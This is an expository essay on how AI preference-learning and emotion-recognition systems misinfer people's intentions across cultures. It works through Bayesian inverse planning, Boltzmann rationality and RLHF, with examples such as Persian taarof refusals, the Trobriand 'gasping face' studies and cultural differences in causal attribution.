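# Misreading intentions across cultures as a failure of preference learning

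## How machines infer intentions, and where culture enters

In preference learning, a machine estimates what people want from their actions, choices, ratings or words. It cannot observe wants directly, so every method relies on an assumption about how wants produce behaviour. An assumption that fits one community can fail in another where the same act follows a different convention, and the machine then infers goals that people do not have.

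At the end of a taxi ride in Iran, the driver may wave the money away and say, "Be my guest this time." A visitor might thank him and get out. *We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) uses this scene to introduce taarof, the Persian system of ritual politeness, under which the passenger should insist on paying. When a driver pretends not to want payment, a young Tehrani told IranWire, "of course you know he doesn't mean it". The driver's words are a ritual refusal, which convention requires whether or not the speaker wants the thing on offer. *Offers and expressions of thanks as face enhancing acts* (Koutlaki, 2002) drew on recorded conversations and interviews with native speakers and described a strong convention of refusing any offer or invitation at least once, and often more than once.

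Suppose that a software assistant handles the passenger's payments and has to decide whether the driver wants the money. The driver's intention is what he is trying to bring about, as distinct from the gesture itself and its effects. The assistant's explanation of the gesture is an attribution. Engineers describe what the driver wants with a reward function, a rule that gives each situation or action a number for how much he wants it. They describe his conduct with a policy, a rule for how likely he is to do each thing in each situation. A behaviour model takes a reward function and produces a policy. The assistant sees only the driver's conduct, so it needs a behaviour model to work back to his reward function.

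### Working back from behaviour to goal

Cognitive scientists call this kind of reasoning inverse planning. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (Chen, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a woman who walks past a Korean and a Lebanese food truck to reach a Mexican one. An observer who assumes she weighs her tastes against the effort of walking can infer that she knew the Mexican truck was there and prefers its food.

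Bayes' rule puts the inference into symbols:

$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{behaviour}) \propto P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{goal}) \times P(\text{goal})$$

Once the observer has seen the behaviour, the probability of a goal is proportional to the probability that a person with that goal would behave this way, multiplied by the probability of the goal before the observation. Statisticians call these two factors the likelihood and the prior.

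The assistant's conclusion can depend heavily on the likelihood it assumes, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the assistant starts out 95% sure that a driver wants his fare and gives a 5% chance that he means to offer a free ride. A driver who means to offer a free ride will wave the money away 90% of the time. If the assistant assumes that a driver who wants the fare would wave it away only 1% of the time, then seeing the gesture lowers its confidence that he wants the money from 95% to about 17%. If it assumes 85%, as it might for a driver who follows taarof, its confidence stays at about 95%. Because drivers would usually make the gesture either way, it provides almost no evidence, and the assistant relies on its prior belief that taxi drivers generally want to be paid.

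The likelihoods have to come from somewhere, and the usual source is a behaviour model known as Boltzmann rationality, in which people choose better actions more often, with random errors:

$$P(\text{action}) \propto \exp(\beta \times \text{value})$$

The number β, often called the rationality parameter, sets how reliably the person picks the best option. At β = 0 every choice is random, and as β grows towards infinity the choices approach perfection (*Human irrationality*, 2021). If one of two options is better by one unit of value, a person with β = 1 picks it 73% of the time, and a person with β = 3 picks it 95% of the time.

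The formula gives both of the likelihoods above for the taxi driver. Suppose the fare is worth 5 units to him. Under taarof, taking the money at once looks rude, which lowers its value to him by 2 units, to 3. If he waves the money away first, the passenger insists 95% of the time, so the gesture is worth 4.75. At β = 1, he waves the money away about 85% of the time. Without the penalty for rudeness, and with passengers insisting only 5% of the time, waving the money away is worth 0.25 and taking it is worth 5, so the probability that he waves it away is just under 1%. The driver wants the fare equally in both calculations, and only the conventions around him change.

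A high β makes the outsider's mistake worse. With β = 2 and the outsider's assumptions, the chance that a fare-seeking driver refuses falls below 0.01%, so the outsider takes the refusal as near-proof of generosity. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports more generally that overestimating β harms inference more than underestimating it, and that when a person makes a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. The driver's choice is good by his own standards, but it counts as a blunder under the outsider's assumptions, so the likelihood of his true reward falls in the same way.

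In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) justify the formula by deriving it for a person who settles for options that are good enough on average and is otherwise as unpredictable as that allows. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) acknowledges that the formula is practical but argues that inferring people's values accurately will take richer models of how they fall short of ideal rationality. Behaviour alone is often not enough to determine which model is right, so the designer has to choose.

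### Three kinds of system

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the most literal version of the scheme. The system watches someone perform a task, such as steering a vehicle or guiding a robot arm, and infers the reward function that would explain their actions. In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) write IRL as Bayes' rule with a reward function in place of the goal and a sequence of actions in place of the behaviour.

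Developers commonly fit chatbots to human preferences by having raters compare two answers, then training a reward model to predict which answers people prefer. Jeon and colleagues treat this as the same problem as IRL, because a rater and a demonstrator both choose from a set of options. The rater chooses between the two answers on the screen, but the designer has to guess what else a demonstrator could have done. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can make the inferred reward worse. For a pair of answers, the Boltzmann formula gives the probability of choosing one as a logistic function of the difference between their rewards, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that the standard version sets β to 1.

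Classifiers that label emotion, hostility or threat usually contain no explicit reward function, but the same components enter through their training data. A classifier takes in a face, a voice, a message or a video clip and returns a label such as "angry" or "threatening". The people who labelled the examples applied their own behaviour model, the share of hostile examples acts much like a prior, and the list of permitted labels determines which explanations are possible.

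### Where culture can spoil the result

The taxi driver illustrates a failure in the likelihood, because the act means something other than the observer supposes. Observers can misread both refusals and insistence. William Beeman, who wrote a book on Persian language and status, told the Los Angeles Times that when Americans offer tea to an Iranian guest and hear "no", they say "OK", and the guest goes without tea that he wanted (*In the Persian world of ‘ta’arof’*, 2015). When Gohari Sadr and colleagues asked non-Iranians to imagine a host in Iran pressing chocolate on them with the words "I won't take no for an answer", one replied, "Excuse me? I said no!" Western listeners may also take ritual insistence for dishonesty, according to *How Ta’ārof works* (Ghaderi, 2025).

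Machines also make this kind of likelihood error in languages other than Persian. *Read the Room, Read the Image* (2026) tested whether models that process both text and pictures recognise indirect requests. The models rarely failed to apply a community's conventions in English but frequently did in Korean, where they often identified the surface meaning of a remark but missed that the speaker was asking for something.

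Chen and colleagues offer a way to include such conventions in the behaviour model. Their model subtracts physical effort and social discomfort from the reward of an action, and the discomfort shrinks as a relationship becomes more intimate. Two people who bite from the same burrito are therefore probably close, unless they had another reason to share, such as there being only one left. The model captured the judgments of 1,554 participants across six experiments, all in the United States. Elsewhere, different acts may cause discomfort. In some communities, even people on fairly formal terms ordinarily eat from a communal dish, kiss a new acquaintance on the cheek or disclose their salaries, and an observer who assumed American norms would see intimacy in these acts. Chen and colleagues suggest that closeness may lower discomfort everywhere while the list of uncomfortable acts varies, but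 they have not yet tested this outside the United States.

The prior can fail even when the observer knows what the act usually means. *What Are They Up To?* describes reading intentions as a trade-off between what the observer sees and what the observer already expects, with expectations mattering most when the scene is ambiguous. Duncan (1976), in *Differential Social Perception and Attribution of Intergroup Violence*, showed White undergraduates a videotape of an ambiguous shove, which they labelled as more violent when a Black person did the shoving. Sagar and Schofield (1980), in *Racial and behavioral cues in Black and White children's perceptions*, studied 40 Black and 40 White sixth-grade boys. Both groups rated ambiguous acts as meaner and more threatening when the actor was Black, so people can hold a hostile prior about their own group. *Experimentally induced social threat increases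 paranoid thinking* found that players in an economic game likewise attributed more harmful intent to partners from the opposing political camp.

These experiments varied race and politics rather than convention. They also cannot fully separate the prior from the likelihood, since a viewer might believe that a shove means something different when a different person does it. They do establish that the actor's identity can change the attribution even when the act is the same. Language models show a related effect. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that four models agreed less with the same text when the prompt attributed it to a person from China. This is only suggestive, because agreeing with a text is different from judging intentions.

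In other cases the true motive is missing from the hypothesis space, the list of explanations available to the system. Koutlaki recorded a man repaying a friend who had lent him cash for a second-hand car. The lender refused repeatedly, swearing by God that he did not want the money, then took it and counted it. He then refused an extra £20 for a dinner they had shared. A system whose list contains only "wants the money" and "does not want the money" has to explain this as a change of mind. Koutlaki's explanation is that the lender expected to get his money back but also wanted to show generosity and put his friend's needs first.

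Bayes' rule cannot recover a motive that is missing from the list. Such a motive in effect has a prior of zero, which no evidence can raise, and the listed motives share all the probability. According to *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), this is why even a robot that carefully tracks its own uncertainty can fail, because it compares the hypotheses with one another and never checks whether any of them fits the evidence.

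Sometimes a system misreads a preference because it leaves out what the person believes. Rane and colleagues imagine a woman who loves a bakery but does not realise that she could reach it through an unlocked building, so she buys her coffee at a fast-food outlet. In their simulations of such cases, a system that inferred only rewards concluded, confidently and wrongly, that the person preferred the place she went to, while a system that also inferred how she saw the map got her preference right. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) makes the general point that an action that looks like an error can be nearly optimal given what the person believes about the world. The taxi driver believes that his passenger will insist on paying, but with a foreign passenger he may be wrong and lose a fare he wanted.

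### Misreading, different values and noise

A system misreads someone when it attributes a goal the person doesn't have. It makes no mistake when it correctly reports a goal its designers wouldn't share. For example, Brown and Levinson's influential theory of politeness treats an offer as a threat to the hearer's freedom, because accepting it creates a debt. Koutlaki argues from fieldwork that Iranians do not feel social debt as a burden and that offers raise the standing of both sides. An assistant that blocked offers to spare an Iranian user the obligation would therefore be misreading that user, while one that learned that the user welcomes mutual obligation would be correct, even if its designers would find such ties stifling. A misreading calls for a better behaviour model, but when the designers' values differ from the user's, they have to decide whose values the system should serve.

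Discounting every Persian refusal would also be a misreading. Ritual and genuine refusals share many features, and according to *Refusals of invitations and offers in Persian* (2016), listeners cannot always use those features to tell them apart. Koutlaki's informants complained both of hosts who press food on guests who really are full and of guests who leave half-hungry because nobody insisted enough.

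Noise, such as a driver misspeaking or forgetting the fare because his phone rings, tends to cancel out over many rides, but a convention shifts the evidence in the same direction on every ride. If the assistant pools its rides to learn whether the city's drivers as a group want their fares, more data therefore makes it surer of the wrong answer. Using the outsider's numbers from the earlier example, it begins with odds of 19 to 1 that the drivers want their fares. Each refusal divides those odds by 90, so they fall to almost 5 to 1 against after one ride and more than 400 to 1 against after two.

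Standard preference learning can account for accidental departures from a person's preferences, but not for conventional ones. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, point out that a fixed β treats every departure from a person's true preferences as uniform random noise. They lower β for individual ratings that a language model judges likely to reflect a cognitive bias, such as clinging to a first impression. That makes sense for errors of reasoning, but the taxi driver has made none. Lowering β for his refusal would lead the assistant to ignore it, which happens to be about right in his case, but the assistant would learn nothing about what the refusal is for.

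### What counts as a culture

Anthropologists and psychologists use the term cultural learning for the way people acquire behaviour and knowledge from others, and *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models* (2025) lists its main forms as imitation, instruction and collaboration. For the purpose of reading intentions, culture means the conventions and shared expectations that people learn this way and rely on to act and to interpret the actions of others. By this definition, a profession, a generation or a neighbourhood can have a culture, as well as a nation.

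National and ethnic labels are only a rough guide to which conventions a person follows. Gohari Sadr and colleagues gave Persian etiquette scenarios to 33 people in three groups of 11. When a scenario called for taarof, native Persian speakers gave the expected response 81.8% of the time, heritage speakers 60.0% and non-Iranians 42.3%. The language models in the study scored about the same as the non-Iranians. The groups were small, but the differences between them were large, and even the native speakers departed from the expected response nearly one time in five. The Los Angeles Times also reported that taarof is much stronger in Iran and among immigrants than among their American-born children.

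Different cultures can also share a convention, and people within one culture can differ. Gohari Sadr and colleagues note that Chinese, Japanese and Arab etiquette also calls for refusing a gift at first, and an Iranian American from Texas told the Los Angeles Times that taarof was a lot like Southern manners. Within Korean, *Read the Room, Read the Image* traced some of the models' errors to differences between generations. Researchers still tend to sort people by nationality, ethnicity or language because those are easy to record, so a gap between two national samples may partly reflect age, migration or schooling.

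## Finding out which signals of intention carry over between cultures

Designers can't measure every convention in every community, so it helps to know which behaviour they can interpret without local knowledge. A signal carries over between two communities if people with a given goal produce it about equally often in both. Designers can then measure that frequency, which is the likelihood in Bayes' rule, in one community and use it in both.

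Few experiments measure that likelihood directly. Most show people a clip or a photograph and ask what the person in it wants or feels. Researchers can score the answers for accuracy only if they know what the person was trying to do. Otherwise they can score only agreement, and two communities may share the same wrong reading of a face.

### Movement

The strongest evidence that signals of intention carry over between cultures comes from a computer game. Barrett, Todd and colleagues (2005), in *Accurate judgments of intention from motion cues alone*, put pairs of German speakers in separate rooms in Berlin, where each used a mouse to steer an arrowhead around an otherwise empty screen. The program gave the arrowheads momentum and a top speed, so they moved a little like bodies. In each round the experimenters told the pair to act out one of six interactions: chasing, fighting, courting,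 following, guarding or playing. They did not explain how, and asked only that an onlooker be able to tell what was going on. Whenever a third participant in another room named the interaction correctly, all three earned one Deutschmark.

Ten trios produced 40 recordings of each interaction. Barrett and colleagues kept the four of each kind that judges had identified most accurately and showed them to 12 other German adults. These viewers picked the right label out of six 75% of the time, compared with the 17% expected from guessing. Chasing (88%) and courting (85%) were easiest to identify. Guarding was hardest (63%), and viewers mistook it for play a quarter of the time.

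Berliners had both made and judged the clips, so the judges might have relied on cues that only people with the same upbringing would recognize. To check, Barrett and colleagues took a simpler version of the task to the Shuar, who hunt and garden in the Ecuadorian Amazon and had almost never used a computer. This version left out courting and guarding, replaced the arrowheads with dots and offered two labels at a time, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The 23 Shuar adults chose correctly 79% of the time, and 40 German adults 80%. Both groups also made similar mistakes, wrongly choosing "playing" more often than any other label.

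The two groups match less closely on individual types of interaction. The Shuar recognised fighting, the interaction that matters most to a threat detector, 71% of the time, and the Germans 83%. Each Shuar participant saw three clips of each type, so the Shuar score for fighting is based on 69 judgments. The difference is not statistically significant, but a sample this small could easily miss a real one.

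A bigger reservation is that Germans made all the clips, the experimenters paid them to be understood, and the ambiguous clips were removed. The Shuar can evidently read clear German movement, but nobody tested whether Germans can read Shuar movement, or how well either group reads people who are not trying to communicate. In an earlier version of the game, with stricter instructions and no payments, accuracy was only 49%. Barrett and colleagues call any conclusion about universality tentative because they compared just two cultures. Pica, Jackson and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing Biological Motion Perception in Two Distinct Human Societies*, worked with another Amazonian people, the Mundurucu, but their task was to judge which way a figure made of moving lights was walking, not what it intended.

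Still, there is good reason to expect movement cues to carry over, since someone who wants to catch a fleeing person has to close the distance whatever the local customs. In the recordings, chasers and followers both stayed behind the other player, but chasers averaged about 740 pixels a second and followers about 140. Fighters turned sharply and often. Barrett and colleagues report that in earlier work, several simple ways of combining such cues, including a small neural network, came close to human accuracy. A machine can therefore judge intentions fairly well from speed, heading and turning.

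An observer can infer a pursuer's immediate goal from their path across the ground, but that path can look the same whether the pursuer is a mugger or someone returning a dropped wallet.

### One face, two readings

Faces are much less dependable. For *The fear gasping face as a threat display in a Melanesian society* (2016), Crivelli, Russell and colleagues worked in the Trobriand Islands of Papua New Guinea with photographs that psychologists treat as standard expressions of emotion. One shows raised brows, wide eyes and an open, stretched mouth. Western researchers usually label this expression fear, but Crivelli and colleagues call it the gasping face.

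In the first study, 72 Trobriand adolescents chose among six photographs of the same woman. Half matched a face to an emotion word, and 56% picked the gasping face for anger. The other half matched a face to a message, and 69% picked the gasping face for "back off or I will attack you". Only 6% of each group chose the scowl, which Western researchers label anger.

Crivelli and colleagues had not expected this, so they ran a second study with a different photographed model and a simpler question. They showed 58 other Trobriand adolescents and 58 adolescents in Madrid four photographs of a man and asked them to touch the face of the one who wanted to start a fight. Among the Trobrianders, 78% touched the gasping face and 16% the scowl. The Spaniards chose the scowl most often, but only 47% of them did so. The share of Trobrianders who chose the gasping face was nearly the same on two distant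 islands, at 77% and 79%.

Kret and Straffon (2018), in *Reply to Crivelli et al*, object to the photographs. They argue that in a true gasp the mouth hangs open and largely hides the teeth, as in Edvard Munch's *The Scream*. The photographs show lips pulled back from the teeth, an expression that may have evolved from movements made before biting. Artists in many societies have depicted bared teeth to frighten enemies or evil spirits, as in the Gorgon of Greek myth and the gargoyles on medieval European churches. Kret and Straffon conclude that people read this face as threatening far more widely than Crivelli and colleagues supposed.

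Kret and Straffon may well be right about the mouth, but their objection doesn't explain the cultural difference. Trobrianders and Spaniards saw the same photographs and chose differently, and a European tradition of gargoyles doesn't explain why adolescents in Madrid preferred the scowl. The objection matters more for common research databases, where Kret and Straffon point out that the category "fear" mixes bared-teeth faces with true gasps. Developers who train emotion-recognition software on these databases inherit that mixture.

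Trobriand participants chose the gasping face most often for anger, but it was also their most common choice for fear, at 39%. Crivelli and colleagues suspect that this is because Trobriand emotion words cover a broad range of states. Only 11% matched the gasping face to the message "don't hurt me, I don't want to fight", which supports that explanation. They also caution that they used only a few still photographs of Westerners and that adults might answer differently from adolescents.

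Members of the team answered their critics in Jarillo, Fridlund and colleagues (2018), *Rejoinder to Kret and Straffon*, and two of them returned to the dispute in Patterson, Fridlund and Crivelli (2023), *Four Misconceptions About Nonverbal Communication*. The 2023 paper quotes Paul Ekman, the psychologist most closely associated with the view that emotional expressions are universal. Ekman wrote that his view would be wrong if most people in one country judged an expression to show one emotion and most people in another judged it to show a different one. Patterson and colleagues say the Trobriand study meets this condition.

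It comes close. Ekman showed people a face and asked what they saw in it, whereas Crivelli and colleagues gave people a word or a story and asked which face fitted. Their method allows one face to be the most common choice for both anger and fear, as happened in their study. But a threat detector has to pick out the face of someone about to attack, and the two groups plainly disagreed about which face that was.

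### Good or bad, but not which emotion

Designers have reason not to treat the Trobrianders as a special case. In *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers*, Gendron, Hoemann and colleagues (2020) found a different pattern of disagreement in northern Tanzania. They showed six posed faces to 43 Hadza adults and 45 Americans and asked them to say in their own words what each person was feeling. The Americans gave the expected emotion 73% of the time and the Hadza 24%. The Hadza often named an action, such as crying or looking, instead of a feeling.

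About two thirds of both groups called the scowl angry, but the Hadza also used their word for anger for 26% of the pouting faces, 21% of the gasping faces and 17% of the wrinkled noses. Gendron and colleagues suggest that the word may have to cover a range of mental states, since a dictionary of the Hadza language contained only 21 clear terms for them. Or the Hadza may express anger with a variety of faces.

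In a second study, participants did not have to find words. Instead, 54 Hadza and 48 Americans heard a short story about an emotional event and chose which of two faces matched it. When the faces differed only in pleasantness, the Hadza chose the expected one 77% of the time. When the faces were alike in both pleasantness and intensity, such as a scowl and a gasp, the Hadza's rate fell to 64%, while the Americans still chose the expected face 87% of the time.

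Tests with different numbers of options are easier to compare after a correction for guessing, which Gendron and colleagues also use:

$$\text{corrected score} = \frac{p - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

Here *p* is the share of expected answers and *k* is the number of options. A score of 0 means pure guessing and 1 means perfect agreement. The Shuar score for movement is 0.58. The Hadza score is 0.54 when the faces differ in pleasantness and 0.28 when they differ only in the particular emotion. The tasks were too different for small gaps between scores to matter, but the drop to 0.28 is large.

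Results for the gasping face were mixed among the Hadza too. Given a story about fear, they chose it 72% of the time over faces that were equally unpleasant and intense, which matches the Western label rather than the Trobriand reading. The figure was 65% for people with no schooling and little Swahili, the language through which much outside influence reaches them. But when asked to describe the face in their own words, nine Hadza called it angry and only three called it fearful. A designer could not safely apply the Trobriand reading to the Hadza.

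Results depend heavily on how researchers ask the question. Gendron and colleagues count eleven experiments on emotion perception in small-scale societies published since 2008. Four support universal recognition, and three of those had people choose from a fixed set of options. The other seven found substantial variation. Fixed options can make even invented emotion categories look universal, because people settle on the best answer available or rule out those they have already used.

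### The case for universal expressions

Ekman claimed that people who feel the same emotion and are not trying to hide it make the same face, wherever they come from. Much of the evidence against him concerns how people interpret faces that actors posed for a camera, rather than the faces people make when they feel an emotion.

Gallant, Mazerolle and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions*, reviewed 21 studies of the faces that people from different cultures make. They conclude that spontaneous expressions are largely shared and that posed ones vary more. Their most persuasive evidence comes from athletes at the 2004 Olympics, whose faces looked much alike across cultures at the moment of victory or defeat. Within a few seconds, athletes from countries that stress group harmony were masking their feelings more than athletes from countries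 that stress self-expression. Psychologists call the norms behind such masking "display rules".

If that is right, the Trobriand and Hadza experiments may exaggerate how much cultures differ, because both used posed photographs. But Gendron and colleagues report that an earlier study in small-scale societies found little difference between how people read moving and still faces, so using moving faces may not change the results. The studies that Gallant and colleagues reviewed also mostly compared North Americans, Europeans and East Asians, and the groups they list include no small-scale society. In their tabulation, 8 of the 14 studies that looked only at spontaneous expressions found some cultural difference, usually in how strongly or how often people showed a feeling.

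Critics sometimes overreach as well. *The relational ground of emotion* (2026) cites rituals in which a moral code called Safuu forbids people to show pain, and treats them as a direct refutation of universal spontaneous expression. The rituals are weak evidence against it, because Ekman made an exception for people who hide what they feel. They do matter for a machine that sees only the face, because it cannot tell hidden pain from no pain.

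Even an expression that people everywhere make spontaneously could be a poor guide to what someone feels. Patterson and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants left a laboratory by the door they had come in through and found a small, bright green room with a red chair where the corridor had been. Almost all of them said they were surprised and that their faces had shown it, but only 5% had made the textbook surprised expression. A system that relied on that expression to detect surprise would have missed it in nearly everyone, with no cultural difference involved.

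The same feeling can also go with different intentions. An angry person may want to hit someone, get an apology or be left alone. Patterson and colleagues think facial expressions are better understood as tools for influencing other people: a scowl is for making someone give way, a pout for getting help and a smile for inviting company. On this account, expressions are directly relevant to intention, but their meaning depends on who is present and what has just happened, most of which a photograph leaves out.

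Smiles come closest to a shared signal, but they too carry over only partly. All of the Trobrianders who matched faces to emotion words chose the smile for happiness. Yet *Data-driven psychophysical methods to diversify SIAs and address bias* (2026), a review about animated characters and robots, reports that people in Western societies associate broad smiles with competence, while in Eastern societies such smiles may suggest naivety or untrustworthiness. Viewers in both may see that the person is pleased but disagree about whether to trust them.

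### Agreement without truth

People also see threat in expressionless faces. Stahelski, Radeke and Reavis (2023), in *Social perception inferences of computer-generated faces*, recruited 400 people online, 200 in India and 200 in the United States, to rate three computer-generated heads. The heads were bald, looked European and differed in structural features that earlier raters had associated with threat. Both samples found the same head the most threatening, but the Indians found it less threatening than the Americans did, rating it 4.08 on average on a seven-point scale, against 3.20. (Lower numbers must mean more threatening here, although the paper describes the scale the other way round.) The samples' ratings of the other two heads did not differ significantly.

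Stahelski and colleagues suggest that Indians see faces more positively because their culture puts more weight on harmony. Careless or confused answers could also have produced part of the gap. English was probably a second language for most of the Indian participants, and the survey had no attention checks. The Indians' emotion labels for the most threatening head also varied more, with 14% calling it happy, compared with 3% of the Americans.

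The broad agreement is more worrying than the gap, because a computer-generated head has no intentions and the shared impression of threat therefore cannot be accurate. A classifier trained on such ratings might reproduce human opinion well in both countries and still be no help in telling who is dangerous. The evidence on movement is more trustworthy than the evidence on faces, mainly because the experimenters in the arrowhead game knew what the players were trying to do.

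### An ordering of signals

It is harder to tell whether gestures and calls carry over, because fewer researchers have studied them across cultures. *The Multilingual CID-5* (2015) used figures made of moving lights to study gestures between people. Its introduction reports that observers can tell from the lights alone that a gesture is communicative, and often what it is for, but that little was known about whether this holds across cultures and languages. Stahelski and colleagues mention the encouraging result that Indians and Americans were about equally good at identifying ten emotions in videos of a Hindu dancer, who used her face, hands and body. However, an acted emotion visibly resembles the real one, which helps the viewer. An Iranian taxi driver's wave of the hand is a polite opening to payment only by convention, so viewers have no resemblance to guide them.

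Calls can be ambiguous even to people within the culture. Crivelli and colleagues describe a high, undulating scream that Trobriand Islanders use as a threat before fights between villages. The same scream can announce very good news, and listeners need the context to know which it is. A system that classified the scream as aggression from its sound alone would be right only some of the time.

Ritual speech such as taarof carries over least well between cultures, because its literal meaning can be the opposite of what the speaker wants. A visitor from another society with ritual refusals may guess correctly, but can't tell from the words alone whether the convention applies.

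| Signal | What a system can carry over | How firm the placing is |
|---|---|---|
| One person's movement relative to another | The immediate goal, such as catching, following or fighting | Fairly firm for clear cases, but it rests on one comparison of two groups |
| Pleasant or unpleasant face | Roughly whether the person is in a good or bad state | Firm, with similar results in several small-scale societies |
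| Scowl, gasp or other particular expression | Weak evidence about emotion, and weaker evidence about intention | Firm for posed photographs, disputed for spontaneous faces |
| Gestures and calls | Perhaps that the person is trying to communicate | Provisional, because direct comparisons are few |
| Ritual refusals and offers | Very little from the literal words | Firm for Persian, likely for similar conventions elsewhere |

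The first two rows could arguably change places. More societies have contributed evidence on pleasant and unpleasant faces than on movement, but a pleasant face is a much weaker clue to what someone is trying to do. The order also applies only to single signals in their clearest form, so ambiguous movement may well be harder to interpret than an obvious smile.

A designer can reasonably start with likelihoods measured elsewhere when the signal is a clear movement, but particular expressions, gestures and ritual speech need local measurements. Without them, the cautious choice is to assume that people with different goals would produce the signal about equally often, so that it hardly changes the system's estimate of a person's goal.

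## Allowing for different explanations of the same act

Observers can agree about what a person did and still disagree about why. The psychologist Joan Miller collected a story from an Indian adult about a motorcycle accident. The passenger fell and hit his head, and the driver, a lawyer, left him at a hospital and went on to court. The narrator thought this was wrong, but explained that the lawyer had a duty to his client and that the injury might not have looked serious. An American explaining the same incident called the driver irresponsible and thought he was chasing career success.

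The American explained the act by the lawyer's character or wishes (a dispositional attribution), while the Indian explained it by his circumstances and duties (a situational attribution). These explanations lead to different predictions. If the lawyer cares more about his career than about injured people, he will probably neglect others too. If he left because of his duty to a client, he would have stayed on a free afternoon. A system that wrongly adopted the American's explanation would misjudge what the lawyer wants whenever no client is waiting.

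### Character or circumstances

*Culture and the Development of Everyday Social Explanation* (Miller, 1984) compared Americans in Chicago with Hindus in Mysore, in southern India. Miller asked children and adults to describe and explain good and bad things that people they knew had done. Among adults, the Americans cited general character traits about twice as often as the Indians did, and context about half as often. Eight-year-olds in the two places hardly differed, which suggests that people learn these ways of explaining behavior as they grow up. According to *Culture and Systems of Thought* (Nisbett, Peng and colleagues, 2001), the Americans typically cited traits such as recklessness or kindness, while the Indians cited social roles, obligations and the physical surroundings.

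Writers on AI alignment have since taken up Miller's result, but it doesn't show which group explained people correctly. Most participants were explaining the behaviour of people they knew. If duty influences behaviour more in Mysore than in Chicago, both groups could have been right about their acquaintances. The motorcycle story avoids part of this problem because an Indian and an American explained the same act, but nobody asked the lawyer for an explanation.

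In *Culture and Cause*, Morris and Peng (1994) showed American and Chinese students the same cartoons of a fish moving in relation to a group of other fish, and asked how far internal or external forces caused its movement. The Chinese students gave more weight to external forces and the Americans to internal ones. The researchers also showed purely mechanical events, such as one object striking a football and sending it forward. According to Morris, Menon and Ames, in *Culturally Conferred Conceptions of Agency*, the two groups explained these alike, so the Chinese students were not more inclined to cite external forces for every kind of event.

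Morris and Peng's result is compatible with the agreement between Germans and Shuar in the arrowhead game, because two people can see a fish swim ahead of its group and disagree about whether it is leading or fleeing.

Morris and Peng also compared how English-language and Chinese-language newspapers explained two mass murders committed in the United States in 1991, one by a Chinese physics student and the other by an American postal worker. American reporters stressed the killers' personalities, describing one as having "a short fuse". Chinese reporters paid more attention to relationships and circumstances, such as a killer's isolation from his community. One killer came from each country, so a wish to excuse a compatriot probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Chinese and American survey respondents also weighed the causes of the murders differently, which suggests that the difference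 isn't limited to reporters and editors.

### How far the difference extends

Researchers disagree about what explains these results. Nisbett and colleagues attribute them to a general style of thinking, in which East Asians attend to the whole scene and Westerners to the main object in it. They cite later work in which Chinese participants referred to surrounding forces more often than Americans did when explaining ambiguous physical events, such as why something floats. For simple collisions and levers, the two groups gave almost identical explanations.

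Morris and colleagues propose a narrower difference, that Americans readily see individuals as the source of events, while Chinese observers readily see groups that way. In one test, American and Hong Kong students read about a badly adjusted employee who caused trouble in a team. The Americans tended to blame the employee's character, while the Hong Kong students tended to blame the team's. Blaming the team might still be a way of blaming the employee's circumstances, so the researchers wrote a second story that presented the individual and the group separately. Some participants read about a bull that charged a farmer and escaped, and others read about a herd that did the same. Americans gave more weight to disposition when the bull acted alone, and Chinese participants did so when the herd acted.

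The herd result is hard to explain if Chinese observers simply prefer explanations based on circumstances to those based on character. It also matters for collecting labels, because Chinese labellers might explain a lone man's shouting by his situation and a crowd's shouting by its aggressiveness, while American labellers might do the reverse. Applying one "cultural correction" to all of a labeller's answers would then improve some and make others worse.

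East Asians also over-attribute individuals' acts to character. In the classic test, published by Jones and Harris in 1967, participants read an essay for or against Fidel Castro's Cuba and are told that the writer had no choice about which side to take. They still infer the writer's real opinion from the essay. Psychologists call this tendency correspondence bias, and often use "fundamental attribution error" for much the same thing. Nisbett and colleagues describe a version run in Korea and the United States in which some participants first had to write an essay on an assigned side themselves. This experience did not change the Americans' inferences about the other writer, but it made the Koreans' inferences much weaker, which means that Koreans without it had been reading too much into the essay.

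A much larger test supports the view that the bias is widespread. *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) repeated 28 published findings, including an essay experiment by Miyamoto and Kitayama. The project had 15,305 participants in 36 countries and territories, and about half of its 125 samples took each test. FORRT's *Cultural variation in correspondence bias*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists the outcome as successful because participants inferred the writer's attitude partly from the essay. This confirms the bias but not the cultural difference named in the title of Miyamoto and Kitayama's paper.

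The project compared samples from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries with samples from other countries. After correction for multiple comparisons, only 3 of the 28 effects differed significantly between the two groups, and correspondence bias was not among them. Miyamoto objected in *Psychology's Replication Crisis Is Running Out of Excuses* that this comparison put cultures as different as Mexico, Japan and South Africa into one category. Brian Nosek, one of the project's leaders, agreed. Schimmelpfennig, Spicer and colleagues, in *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity*, also question whether the project's design could have revealed cultural differences.

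The objections are fair, since including Mexico in the average could hide a difference between Japan and the United States. But they only explain why the project might have missed a difference. The evidence that East Asians are less prone to the bias comes mostly from smaller studies, many of them by researchers who developed the theory. A designer should expect Korean or Japanese labellers to attribute acts too readily to character too, though perhaps less often or less stubbornly than Americans do.

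### When an outsider does the harm

Labellers' explanations also depend on whose act they are explaining. In 1974 Taylor and Jaggi reported an experiment in southern India in which Hindu adults explained good and bad acts by Hindus and by Muslims. They tended to attribute a Hindu's good acts to character and bad acts to circumstances, and did the opposite for Muslims.

Taylor and Jaggi found this in the same part of India where Miller later found that people favoured explaining acts by circumstances. Miller's participants talked about people they knew, while Taylor and Jaggi's judged members of another religious community as well as their own. Evidently, people who habitually excuse acts by circumstances do not always do so for outsiders.

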